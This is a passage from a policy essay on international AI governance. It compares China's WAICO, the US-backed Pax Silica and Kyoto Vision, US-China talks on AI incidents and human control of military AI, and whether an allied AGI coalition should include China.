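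China's initiative, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), has its headquarters in Shanghai. Its purpose is to promote international cooperation and global governance on AI, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Twelve of the first 29 signatories were Asian and ten were African, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). More countries signed later, including Iran and Vietnam on 31 July, as Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records. On 9 November, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that China had been the first to ratify the agreement. WAICO had 38 founding members by then.

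WAICO's plans for joint research and shared open-source software are the closest it comes to joint development. However, the Chinese business outlet Yicai describes the research as a way to help developing countries benefit from AI, and reports that membership will not unnecessarily restrict any country's AI development. WAICO therefore can't stop its members from racing. According to a Kazakh government notice reproduced by Mail.ru, its work on standards and safe development also covers only civilian uses.

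The two initiatives are not direct equivalents, according to Financial Express, because one deals mostly with governance and the other with supply chains. In principle a country could belong to both, and Kazakhstan does. But in August Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter telling the 35 governments that they could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives". The draft urged countries to "choose deliberately" but did not name China, according to *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*, the report as carried by The Straits Times. Reuters could not establish when the United States would send the letter or whether the wording would change.

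The Kyoto Vision is about how countries fund and carry out science. Its members promised to give researchers better access to AI tools, data, computing power and laboratories, and to support young scientists, according to IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026). The 16 members besides the United States include five of the eight partners MacAskill wants as founders of his project: Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and New Zealand. These five are therefore used to working with Washington on AI, but sharing tools with scientists is a much smaller commitment than sharing control of the most powerful system.

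The talks between the United States and China address more directly the danger that worried the 2015 writers. When Trump visited Beijing in May, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September they added a channel for reporting AI incidents and scheduled the next exchange for November. The White House did not define an incident, which is a serious gap because each government could decide that its own embarrassing accident did not count. Kratsios warned that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", and Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

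Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included this. In the Chinese account, as reported in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said more generally that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

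This promise may not change much even if both governments keep it. Bessent described it as covering any "major military operation", which leaves it unclear whether smaller ones are covered. Participants at the Perry World House meeting warned that a person given too many recommendations by a machine ends up approving them without scrutiny. The promise covers how AI is used and does not limit how powerful a system either country may build. Bessent said that it had nothing to do with competition.

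These talks are still worth having. The experts at the Perry World House meeting recommended starting where interests overlap most, such as avoiding catastrophes and making systems reliable. An incident channel does that. If it works, it could also give each government evidence that the other takes the risks seriously, which the right-hand column of the payoff table requires. But it would be a first step towards rules, and it is possible that neither government will ever want more than rules.

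### A coalition of allies, or one that includes China?

The United States and its allies are the governments most likely to form a coalition. They already cooperate on chips and intelligence, and they would find it easier to trust each other's inspectors. Such a coalition could give the allies some say over American AI. If it also controlled the leading American companies, it could end the race between those companies.

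The 2015 proposal needs China to take part, because a coalition without it would not end the race between states. It might make the race worse, since China would face one larger competitor with a declared plan to build AGI first. The space station suggests the same conclusion, because it was an attractive model only with both former enemies, the United States and Russia, as members.

An allied coalition could leave China out if the coalition's lead were long enough to pause for safety work without China catching up. But by ChinaTalk's estimates, that lead is too short for a project run by several governments, even if Chinese companies lost access to American models.

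China might also be less interested in AGI than Americans assume. Participants at the 2025 meeting thought China had concentrated on using existing models in its economy and government, while American companies pursued AGI. If that is still true, a coalition of allies would have more time than the benchmark scores suggest, as long as the coalition did not lead China to pursue AGI too. The narrowing gap in those scores is a reason to doubt the participants' view, though a country can build strong models for ordinary commercial reasons.

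MacAskill proposes starting with allies and keeping a place open for China. This is more practical than waiting for the United States and China to sign a treaty. But the first members would choose the site, the voting rules and the model's goals, so China would later be joining a system that its rivals had designed, much as the Soviet Union would have been under the Baruch Plan. The founders could avoid this by leaving those decisions open or by guaranteeing China a veto over some of them from the start, but either step would reduce the control that is meant to attract the United States.

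American pressure on countries to choose sides makes a later merger harder. Kazakhstan belongs to both Pax Silica and WAICO, and Indonesia has joined WAICO and endorsed the Kyoto Vision. Countries with ties to both powers could host a joint laboratory or supply inspectors whom both would accept, but fewer will be able to if Washington makes them choose.
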